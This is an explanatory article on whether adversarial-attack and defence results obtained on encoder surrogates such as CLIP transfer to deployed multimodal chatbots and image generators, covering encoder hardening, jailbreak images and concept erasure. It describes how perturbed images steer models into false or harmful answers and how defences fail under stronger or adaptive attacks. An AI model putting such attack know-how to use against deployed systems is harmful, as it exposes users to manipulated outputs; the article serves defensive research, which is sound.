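# When safety results on encoder surrogates transfer to deployed generative systems

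## Encoders, generative systems and what a surrogate stands for

Researchers often study the safety of a generative AI system by experimenting on a surrogate, a smaller or more open model that stands in for the target system. They do this because the systems people use, such as chatbots that read images and programs that draw them, are large and expensive to run, and many developers keep the internals secret. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one of the most common surrogates. It is a contrastive encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors (lists of numbers) to matching images and captions and dissimilar vectors to mismatched ones. CLIP cannot hold a conversation or generate images, but researchers use it to study attacks on systems that can, and defences for them.

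*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example of this arrangement. Using only public CLIP models, the researchers slightly altered the pixels of the famous photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing so that the models gave it a vector close to the one they give the words "fake news". To a person it still looked like the moon landing. When the researchers showed it to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode, and asked whether the event was real, ChatGPT answered that the image was fake. They had no access to ChatGPT's weights and did not know its architecture, so they could not say whether it contains anything like a CLIP model. The result from the surrogate still held on the target system, which is usually called transfer.

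### How contrastive training works

CLIP consists of two networks trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

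Each training step takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs. The encoders produce *N* image vectors and *N* caption vectors, all scaled to length one, so that multiplying an image vector with a caption vector gives their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. That makes *N*² similarities, of which *N* belong to true pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

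$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that image $i$ is matched to its own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability that caption $i$ is matched to its own image.

Two pairs are enough to see it work. Suppose the encoders currently give these similarities, and $\tau$ is 0.1, so that every entry counts tenfold:

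| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| photo of the car | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Along the rows, the dog photo scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with the car caption, and the car photo scores 4 with its own caption and 2 with the dog caption. The gap is 2 in both rows, so each correct caption has a probability of 0.88 and a loss of −log 0.88, or 0.127. Down the columns, the dog caption scores 3 with its own photo and 2 with the car photo (probability 0.73, loss 0.313), and the car caption scores 4 with its own photo and 1 with the dog photo (probability 0.95, loss 0.049). The overall loss is the average of these four losses, 0.154. Encoders that could not tell the pairs apart would have a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

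Most of the remaining loss comes from the dog caption lying too close to the car photo, so the next update pushes those two vectors apart. If their similarity fell from 0.2 to 0 and nothing else changed, the loss would drop to 0.061. Radford and colleagues did this with batches of 32,768 pairs, or over a billion pairings at each step, nearly all of them mismatched. They learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

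CLIP places images and words in one space, so anyone with the model can compute and increase an image's closeness to the words "fake news", as in the Apollo case. Its training loss depends only on how vectors lie relative to one another. The loss therefore pushes two encoders trained by separate teams on similar captions toward similar groupings of pictures, but nothing makes their vectors match number by number. How closely they match anyway is an empirical question, and CLIP's usefulness as a surrogate depends a good deal on the answer.

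SigLIP, a later contrastive encoder from Google that many newer models build on, replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid loss, as *Firebolt-VL* (2026) notes in describing a model that uses it. The sigmoid loss scores each image-caption pair separately as a match or mismatch, so the captions in a batch no longer compete for probability.

### Where encoders sit in generative systems

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, and it usually has three parts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole as

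$$y=L\big(M(f(I)),\,T\big)$$

where the image encoder $f$ reads the image $I$, the projector $M$ converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model $L$ reads those together with the text prompt $T$ and writes the answer $y$.

The encoder first cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then computes a vector for each patch. These vectors are the image's representation, meaning what a network computes from an input and passes to its later layers. In Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal family from Alibaba, the projector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, as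 entering the language model's context like any other token embedding.

CLIP's loss scores one vector for the whole image, whereas the language model receives many, one for each patch or block of patches. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. An experiment that looks only at CLIP's summary vector therefore measures something close to, but not the same as, what the language model receives.

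In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors, and a generator produces a picture from them. The generator typically starts with random noise and removes it in steps, using the text vectors at each step. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator released in 2022, took its text encoder directly from CLIP. That encoder is small. The base version that Radford and colleagues describe has 63 million parameters and reads at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). CLIP's training used only the vector at the end-of-text position to represent the caption, while Stable Diffusion's generator uses the vectors at every position. Since the prompt reaches the generator only through this encoder, the encoder is an attractive place to try concept erasure, the removal of a subject, a style or a kind of content from what the model can draw.

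### Why researchers use surrogates

The most obvious reason to use an encoder as a surrogate is that it takes far less computation. Qwen3-VL's largest version has 235 billion parameters, of which its image encoder accounts for about 400 million, or less than 0.2 per cent. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats that encoder size as representative of recent advanced models. A university group can retrain a network of 400 million parameters many times with different defences, but could not retrain the full system even once. Attacks on the encoder also take less computation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that optimising an image against the complete model means running all of it forwards and backwards at every step, while an attack on the encoder alone leaves out the language model.

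The other problem is access, which money would not solve. To find the small change that moves a photograph towards a chosen vector, a researcher needs the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Having the weights and gradients is called white-box access. The makers of closed commercial models offer only black-box access, which means that users can send inputs and read the replies. Researchers therefore do the white-box work on an open model, the surrogate, and then use the altered image on the closed one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) already described this set-up, with a public CLIP model as the surrogate and GPT-4 as an example of the system to fool.

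### Three kinds of surrogate

The word "surrogate" covers relationships that have little in common. In the closest one, the surrogate is part of the target system. *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains that LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model widely used in research, connects CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to a language model. An experiment on that encoder is therefore an experiment on LLaVA's front end, but it leaves open whether an effect on the encoder's output persists through the projector and the language model and changes the answer.

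CLIP is a much looser surrogate for ChatGPT. As far as outsiders can tell, it is a separate encoder that shares no weights with ChatGPT, though its training method is similar and its web data probably is too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give two conditions for transfer. A perturbation made on the surrogate must also disturb the target's own encoder, and that disturbance must then carry through the rest of the target and change the text it generates. The first condition holds automatically when the surrogate is part of the target.

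Or the surrogate may be a smaller model of the same type, such as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in place of the 235-billion one. Research on text-only language models often does this. The small model includes everything downstream of the encoder, so the open question is whether behaviour changes with size. But models in the same family may differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen3-VL models use a 300-million-parameter image encoder, while the larger ones use a different encoder. The gap is wider in Gemma 4, Google's open family. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists an encoder of 150 million parameters for the E2B and E4B models and one of 550 million for the larger models, except the 12-billion model, which has neither. Anyone who tests an image attack on the smallest Gemma 4 model and draws conclusions about the largest has therefore changed the encoder as well as the scale.

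### Attacks, defences and measurements

The claim a surrogate is meant to support matters as much as the surrogate itself. "This attack works" means that the attack can succeed, so one clear success on the target establishes it. That is easy to check, since anyone with an account can upload an image.

To say that a defence works is to claim that something will not happen, over a range of inputs that nobody can list in full. This claim is also much harder for outsiders to check on a closed system, because many defences change the model's weights, which only the developer can do. One example is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of methods that retrain only the image encoder and leave the language side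 unchanged. An experimenter may find that the encoder no longer separates a certain face from others, but the complete model may still hold associations with that person in the parts that were not retrained.

Other results are measurements or rankings, such as that one encoder is more robust than another, that one unlearning method makes a model forget more than its rival does, or that errors shrink at a certain rate as models grow. Such results can transfer in part. Suppose methods A, B and C score 60, 50 and 40 on a small model and 30, 20 and 10 on a large one. The order has transferred even though the scores have not, and the order may be all that matters to a developer choosing among the three. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares several designs for image input on language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters to see whether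 the same designs stay ahead as size increases.

### Counting transfer

Transfer, then, is the holding of a result on a model other than the one on which someone obtained it. For a single attack Zhang, Bai and colleagues make this exact. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation made on the surrogate and $y$ the answer the target ought to give. The attack transfers if

$$L\big(M(f(I+\delta)),\,T\big)\neq y$$

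with $f$, $M$ and $L$ all belonging to the target. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, define it as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples.

The formula is less strict than it looks, because a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways and someone or something must judge whether an answer is "not equal to $y$". Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 read each description of an image and decide whether it mentioned the object the attacker had chosen. They also counted an attack as a failure if GPT-4 found the picture badly corrupted. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested portraits of public figures and kept two counts, the first of answers that named the person the attacker intended and the second of all answers that failed to name the right person.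 If ten altered portraits lead a model to name the intended person four times, somebody else five times and the true person once, the attack success rate is 40 per cent on the first count and 90 per cent on the second. The study left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which decline to identify people in images and whose refusals would all have been successes on the second count.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on which images are counted in the denominator. A study that first discards the images that failed on the surrogate tends to report a higher rate for the same attack than one that keeps them all. Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable without adjustment.

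### Checking which encoder is inside

Unlike LLaVA-1.5, many recent multimodal models do not contain CLIP. Most still start from a pretrained encoder, according to Brown and colleagues, but developers now tend to update it along with the rest of the model instead of freezing it. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder first went through CLIP-style training and was then trained together with the projector and the language model. Qwen3-VL starts from the public SigLIP 2 weights, keeps the encoder frozen for one early stage while the projector learns, and then trains all the parts on roughly two trillion tokens. Its encoder therefore differs from the public one, and an attack or defence developed on the public SigLIP 2 weights has been shown only on a related encoder. Since Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL's weights, researchers can extract the retrained encoder and work on that instead.

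Gemma 4 keeps its encoder's weights frozen during pre-training, but the encoder is not CLIP's. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trains its encoder from scratch jointly with the language model, so the encoder is not derived from any public one. Some models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 passes patches of raw pixels into the language model through little more than a linear layer, so it has no image encoder that CLIP could resemble. There is also no clear trend toward or away from separate encoders. Brown and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million parameters.

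With open models, one can check the three facts that determine what kind of surrogate one has: which checkpoint the encoder came from, whether later training changed it, and which of its layers feed the language model. None of these is public for ChatGPT, so a CLIP model can count only as a separate encoder, and an explanation of the Apollo result that relies on a shared component would be a guess.

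## Hardening the image encoder inside a multimodal model

If the surrogate is part of the target system, researchers can transfer a defence by replacing that part with a hardened version. The open multimodal models LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. Researchers can retrain that encoder on its own, so that small changes to an image disturb its output less, and then substitute it for the original. How much this protects the whole system depends on how closely the system's answer follows the encoder's output.

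### The composition argument

The language model $L$ receives an image $I$ only through the encoder $f$ and the projector $M$, so its answer to a prompt $T$ is $L(M(f(I)),T)$. If the encoder gave identical vectors for $I$ and a perturbed image $I+\delta$, the language model would receive the same input for both, and the perturbation could not affect the answer to any prompt. The same reasoning applies to the text encoder of a text-to-image model.

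Real encoders give the original and perturbed images similar but not identical vectors. Let $d=\|f(I+\delta)-f(I)\|$ be the distance between these vectors, and suppose that this difference changes the language model's score for any candidate next word by at most $Kd$. The leading word can then lose at most $Kd$ and its nearest rival can gain at most $Kd$, so the leading word stays ahead if its lead exceeds $2Kd$. With a lead of 1 and $K=0.3$, a distance of $d=1$ leaves a lead of at least 0.4, but $d=2$ could reverse the order. One changed word can then redirect the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each word based on the ones before it.

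$K$ depends on the prompt and on billions of parameters, and a useful bound on it is hard to get. Without one, the claim that nearly the same vector gives nearly the same answer is a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem, and testing it requires attacking the assembled system.

### Fine-tuning against the worst perturbation

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, turned this argument into a training method, which they named FARE. Write $f_0$ for the original CLIP image encoder and $f$ for the copy in training. For each image $I$ the loss is

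$$\text{loss}(I)=\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(I+\delta)-f_0(I)\big\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations that change each colour value in the image by at most the budget $\varepsilon$. A budget of 4/255 allows changes of up to four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person might notice only when looking closely.

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the encoder fixed and uses gradients to search, within the budget, for the altered image $I+\delta$ whose vector lies furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image. The outer step updates the encoder's weights to reduce that distance. Since the search includes the clean image ($\delta=0$), the loss also keeps the clean image's vector close to the original. If the loss for an image is $\eta^2$, the new encoder's vectors for the clean image and every altered version within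 the budget lie within $\eta$ of the original vector, so the altered versions' vectors lie within $2\eta$ of the new clean one. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder is stable and still gives the projector vectors close to the original encoder's.

The method needs no labels or captions. Two passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were enough, and took about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match perturbed photographs to captions naming their ImageNet classes, which tied the result to that set of classes. TeCoA also used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, even though the vectors that multimodal models use can vary in length.

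Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the new image vectors stay close to the originals, CLIP's similarity scores between images and captions change little. The score for an image and any caption changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new image vectors, divided by the length of the original vector. If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, the score changes by at most 0.1. The proof does not cover a language model that takes these vectors as input.

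The training also doesn't fully match the argument, because the loss uses only the encoder's summary vector, while LLaVA reads the vectors for all the patches from the second-last layer. The training therefore doesn't directly constrain what LLaVA receives. The researchers tried including all the vectors in the loss, but this took more memory and computation without improving the results, so they kept using only the summary vector. The stability they observed in the patch vectors is a side effect of this training.

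### What happened after the swap

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B without retraining anything else, then ran white-box attacks on each complete model to spoil its captions and answers. The table gives averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Caption scores are CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. Question-answering scores are the percentage correct. The number after each method is the perturbation budget used in training, in 255ths.

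| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The defence transfers only partly. Under the 4/255 attack, LLaVA with FARE-4 keeps about 40 per cent of its clean score, while LLaVA with the original encoder keeps almost none.

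FARE-4 protects much better against an attacker who wants one particular output. The researchers tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, including a link and false financial advice, on 25 images each. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with FARE-4, at either budget. Forcing an exact sentence is harder than degrading a caption, and a hardened encoder can block the first while only limiting the second.

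### Better encoders than a repaired CLIP

Several groups have since changed the loss. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, trained an encoder called Sim-CLIP+ to maximise the cosine similarity between its vectors for a clean image and a perturbed one. An encoder could meet that goal perfectly but be useless if it gave every image the same vector. They prevented this by holding one of the two vectors fixed while adjusting the other, then swapping their roles. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains over FARE of 1.8 CIDEr points in captioning and 1.4 percentage points in question answering, inside LLaVA at 8/255.

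*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) went well beyond these small steps by comparing encoders with quite different training histories. The AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained on web-scale image-caption pairs, with perturbations present throughout CLIP-style training. Some versions had further adversarial training on ImageNet, while those named AdvXLCLIP did not. These encoders are not trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors, so they cannot simply replace CLIP in a finished model. Malik and colleagues instead ran LLaVA's usual two training stages, which fit the projector and then the language model to the encoder.

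The scores below are averages at a budget of 8/255, twice that used to train the robust encoders. The "strong attack" is a more thorough search within the same budget.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Captions, strong attack | Questions, clean | Questions, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
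| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-only robust classifier | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual encoder, so size does not explain its advantage over FARE. Malik and colleagues argue that FARE cannot become as robust because its vectors must stay close to CLIP's. That may be right, but the two encoders were also trained differently. AdvXLCLIP-L's web-scale training used perturbed images throughout, while FARE was trained briefly on ImageNet. Either the constraint or the difference in training could explain the gap.

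The table also shows that robustness scores depend heavily on how thorough the attack is. FARE's captioning score falls from 39.0 to 13.0 when the attack searches more thoroughly and nothing else changes, so a defence that looks adequate may only have been tested against a weak attack.

### Attacks follow the encoder more than the language model

If the composition argument is right, a perturbation made on one multimodal model should work on another that has the same encoder, even with a different language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo can test this because they share an encoder but have different language models, Vicuna and MPT, and connect them to the encoder differently. When Schlarmann and colleagues showed LLaVA images they had altered using OpenFlamingo, its captioning score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. Images altered using LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to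 8.3.

Malik and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, with the same language model throughout and different encoders. They made altered images at 8/255 on each version of LLaVA and tested them on the others. These are the captioning scores on the COCO dataset:

| Images made on LLaVA with | Tested with CLIP | Tested with FARE-4 | Tested with AdvXL-H | Tested with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
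| No alteration | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE-4 | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Attacks transferred only slightly better between systems that shared a language model. The researchers conclude that transfer depends largely on the encoder, and the two experiments together support this well. The results give weaker support to their claim that attacks transfer strongly within a family of encoders. Images made on AdvXL-H lower the score of AdvXL-G by about 14 per cent, whereas images made on AdvXL-G itself lower it by 58 per cent. Transfer between FARE and CLIP is strong in only one direction. Images made against FARE cut CLIP's score by almost two thirds, but images made against CLIP barely affect FARE.

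That asymmetry can mislead anyone testing a defence. FARE-4 scores 114.1 on images prepared against the original CLIP, which makes it look almost immune, but only 19.1 on images prepared against FARE-4 itself at the same budget. One of the experiments in favour of Sim-CLIP+ has this weakness. Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP+ lowered the success of one jailbreak method on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 28 to 15 per cent, but they prepared the image on MiniGPT-4, not on the hardened LLaVA. The result therefore applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence.

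### Harm that does not depend on a small perturbation

A stable encoder can at best make the model treat a perturbed image like the clean one, and the model may already give harmful answers with a clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests alongside an image. With a clean image, the original model complied with 12 requests and the version with the FARE-4 encoder complied with 13. A perturbation of 16/255 raised those counts to 24 and 15. FARE-4 therefore prevented most of the increase caused by the perturbation, but it did not make the model comply less often when the image was clean.

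The hardened encoder also works less well as perturbations grow. At 64/255, the counts were 36 with the original encoder and 23 with the hardened one, so the image still added ten harmful answers. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. Malik and colleagues tested perturbations of up to 128/255 on roughly 1,200 prompts, using an automatic classifier to count toxic answers. At 16/255, FARE-4 cut the count from 573 to 274, but at 128/255 the count was 626 with FARE-4 and 541 with the original CLIP. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L stayed at 271, so this failure does not extend to every robust encoder. FARE-4 was trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, and its benefit at 16/255 did not carry over to 128/255, which is 32 times the training limit.

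Some attacks show harmful content openly, as legible words or an explicit picture. A good encoder should represent such content accurately, so making the encoder more stable does not address the problem. Hossain and Imteaj tested an attack of this type, which also adds a perturbation, on two LLaVA models. Success rates fell from 82–96 per cent with the original encoder to 64–74 per cent with Sim-CLIP+. The language model's refusal training or a separate filter has to stop the attacks that still succeed.

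Their other toxicity figures need some caution, because two of them contradict each other. For one configuration, they list 43 per cent of outputs as having at least one of six toxic attributes, but 48 per cent as having "toxicity", which is one of the six.

### The cost in accuracy

Hardening usually makes a model worse at ordinary images. Schlarmann and colleagues let users choose how much performance to give up. FARE-2 lowers LLaVA's average clean score by about 5 points, and FARE-4 lowers it by about 11. The loss varies by task. When the encoder works alone as a classifier, FARE-4 reduces average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1 to 61.1 per cent, but accuracy on satellite photographs falls from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent. LLaVA also more often reports objects that are not there. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a picture, its F1 score (which combines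 missed objects and false reports) drops from 84.5 to 76.3.

Estimates of how much hardening reduces ordinary performance differ between groups. Hossain and Imteaj found almost no loss with Sim-CLIP+. The smaller LLaVA's score on COCO captions fell from 118.9 to 115.3, and its question answering improved slightly. Malik and colleagues retrained the related Sim-CLIP encoder at a higher image resolution, and the captioning score fell from 121.3 to 106.8. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent. The encoders and test conditions differed, so the second result does not refute the first, but a developer should expect to measure the loss on the tasks that matter to its users.

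AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE on both clean and attacked images, which is evidence that much of the performance loss from hardening is avoidable. However, it is far more expensive to train and has weaknesses that clean benchmarks don't reveal. As simulated fog thickened from the mildest level to the most severe, LLaVA's captioning score fell by 14 per cent with the original CLIP, 61 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84 per cent with FARE-4. Reduced contrast gave a similar pattern, but under image compression both robust encoders lost less than CLIP. Robustness to an attacker's small perturbations therefore doesn't imply robustness to bad weather, which a vehicle's camera will encounter much more often.

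### Later training, second encoders and other targets

The swap in *Robust CLIP* worked on models that keep their encoder frozen. Many newer models continue training the encoder, which can undo the hardening. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on perturbed images after installing AdvXLCLIP-L. With the encoder frozen, the captioning score under the strong attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5. When they trained the encoder too, the score fell to 35.1, even though this training was meant to increase robustness. Hardening the public SigLIP 2 weights beforehand would therefore give little assurance about the finished system for a model such as Qwen3-VL. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the full model is trained, which avoids the problem but requires access to the finished weights.

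The rest of the system cannot make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues ran the same adversarial training on a LLaVA model with the original CLIP encoder, the captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strong attack was zero.

Some multimodal models combine two encoders to capture finer detail. The perturbation can then act through either one, so the composition argument requires both to be stable. The same researchers paired the robust AdvXL-G with the original CLIP. The pair matched CLIP's score on clean images, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 its COCO captioning score was 10.9, close to CLIP's 8.4 and far below the 75.6 of AdvXL-G alone.

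None of these numbers carries over to a target with a different encoder. The method might, but to test that, a developer would have to train a new encoder and attack the new system. Some targets, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no separate encoder to replace. Outsiders also cannot install a new encoder in ChatGPT.

### What an encoder-only test can certify

An encoder-only test could certify a whole system only if it proved that no perturbation within the budget changes any vector the language model receives. The tests described here merely search for a damaging perturbation, so if they find none, a better search might still succeed.

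High similarity between the vectors for clean and attacked images does not guarantee that the full model is robust. Malik and colleagues measured the vectors after the projector, where they enter the language model. The average cosine similarity between clean and attacked images was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 in their most robust LLaVA. That supports the composition argument, yet the same robust model lost more than half its captioning score under the strong attack. An average over images and directions can hide the few changes that affect the language model most.

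A test's result also depends on how it uses the encoder's output. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to a simple caption such as "a photo of a dog", and every perturbation succeeded. When they compared the same images with richer descriptions of the animals, only 64.8 per cent had become less similar, and only 28.6 per cent had under a method that also compares parts of the image. They therefore trained an encoder on richer descriptions, which raised average accuracy under attack on 15 classification datasets from 31.5 to 35.4 per cent, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The gain was about one point under a second, standard set of attacks. They also report better retrieval of images and captions. These results come from tests of an encoder, and a language model uses the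 encoder's output differently from any of these tests.

Even the ranking of two encoders can change once they are inside a target. In *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA-2 beats FARE-2 as a classifier under attack at 4/255, averaging 27.0 per cent against 20.5. Inside LLaVA, FARE-2 is slightly ahead, by 20.1 to 19.0, but inside OpenFlamingo TeCoA-2 leads again. FARE-2 leads in LLaVA partly because its clean score there is much higher, although TeCoA-2 keeps a slightly larger share of its clean score under attack.

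Encoder tests are still useful for deciding what to try. Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then attacked the mapped vectors in a classification test. The AdvXL encoders did well and encoders trained only on ImageNet did badly. This matched the later results in LLaVA, but only three of the six robust encoders were tried there, two strong and one weak, and the weak one was also the smallest of the three. This evidence is enough to justify dropping a clearly poor candidate before full training, but not to choose between two good ones.

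## Removing concepts through the text encoder of an image generator

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so editing that encoder also affects the image generator. If researchers retrain the encoder until a prompt for an unwanted subject gives the same vectors as a harmless prompt, the generator will produce the harmless picture without any change to its own weights.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain how the text vectors steer the picture. The generator contains cross-attention layers, which feed information from the prompt's vectors into the unfinished picture at every step. At each step it predicts the noise to remove twice, once with the prompt's vectors $c$ and once with those of an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference:

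$$\text{prediction}=\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\big(\Phi(z_t,c)-\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)\big),\qquad \alpha>1$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture and $\Phi$ is the generator. The prompt enters only through $c$, so the composition argument for image encoders also applies. But the generator can still draw the unwanted subject, so the edit works only as long as no prompt produces vectors that make it do so.

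Kim and Qi also note that an edited CLIP encoder can go into any generator that relies on CLIP, whereas methods that edit the generator's layers need redesigning for each new architecture. Many newer generators use CLIP alongside a second kind of encoder, which makes it harder to reuse an edited CLIP encoder this way.

### How TEA trains the encoder

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) use pairs of prompts in *TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment). A concept prompt mentions the thing to remove, and an anchor prompt describes a similar scene without it. To remove sexually explicit content, they had a language model write 50 concept prompts with five anchors each, 250 pairs in all.

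Training then alternates between the encoder and a small network called the discriminator, which takes the vector for one token and outputs $D$, an estimated probability that the vector came from a concept prompt. Each round first updates the discriminator's weights to make this estimate more accurate, then updates the encoder's weights to make it less accurate. The encoder's loss on a concept token is $-\log(1-D)$, which is 2.30 when $D = 0.9$ and 0.69 when $D = 0.5$, where the estimate is no better than chance.

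With that loss alone, the encoder could end up giving every prompt the same vectors. A second loss, for preservation, penalises any change in the direction of the anchor prompts' vectors. Write $h$ for a token's current vector and $h_0$ for the one the original encoder gave it. The full loss is

$$\lambda_a\,\underset{\text{concept tokens}}{\text{mean}}\big[-\log(1-D(h))\big]+\lambda_p\,\underset{\text{anchor tokens}}{\text{mean}}\big[1-\cos(h,h_0)\big]$$

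where $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_p$ set the balance between erasing and preserving.

The discriminator works on every token, including words unrelated to the concept. This matters because a text encoder mixes information between positions. In "a Van Gogh painting of a harbour", the vector at "harbour" also carries some information about Van Gogh. When Farashah and colleagues restricted the training to concept words they had marked by hand, the success rate of one set of attack prompts rose from 1.2 to 28.3 per cent.

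The whole procedure takes about five seconds on one A100 GPU. AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that trains the text encoder against optimised attack prompts, takes about 15 hours. TEA uses no attack prompts in training.

### A bound on the remaining risk

Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on how often the edited system can still draw the concept. Let $h^*(z)$ be the chance that the frozen generator draws the concept when it receives the representation $z$. Let $R_c$ be the average of this chance over a distribution of concept prompts, and $R_s$ the average over a distribution of concept-free prompts. The bound is

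$$R_c\le R_s+\tfrac12 d$$

where $d$ is the divergence between the two sets of representations. To find $d$, take a class of yes-or-no classifiers and look for the one that says "yes" at the most different rates on the two sets. The divergence is twice that difference in rates, so it runs from 0, when no classifier in the class can tell the sets apart, to 2, when one separates them perfectly.

The proof uses the classifiers that flag a representation when $h^*(z)>t$, for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The class of classifiers must include all of these. By the definition of $d$, the share of concept prompts that each one flags exceeds the share of concept-free prompts it flags by at most $d/2$. For either group of prompts, the average of $h^*$ equals the integral of the flagged share over $t$ from 0 to 1. The average for concept prompts therefore also exceeds the average for concept-free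 prompts by at most $d/2$, which gives the bound.

As an example, suppose that after the edit every representation falls into one of three groups:

| Group | Chance that the generator draws the concept | Share of concept-free prompts | Share of concept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95% | 85% |
| B | 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| C | 0.9 | 0% | 5% |

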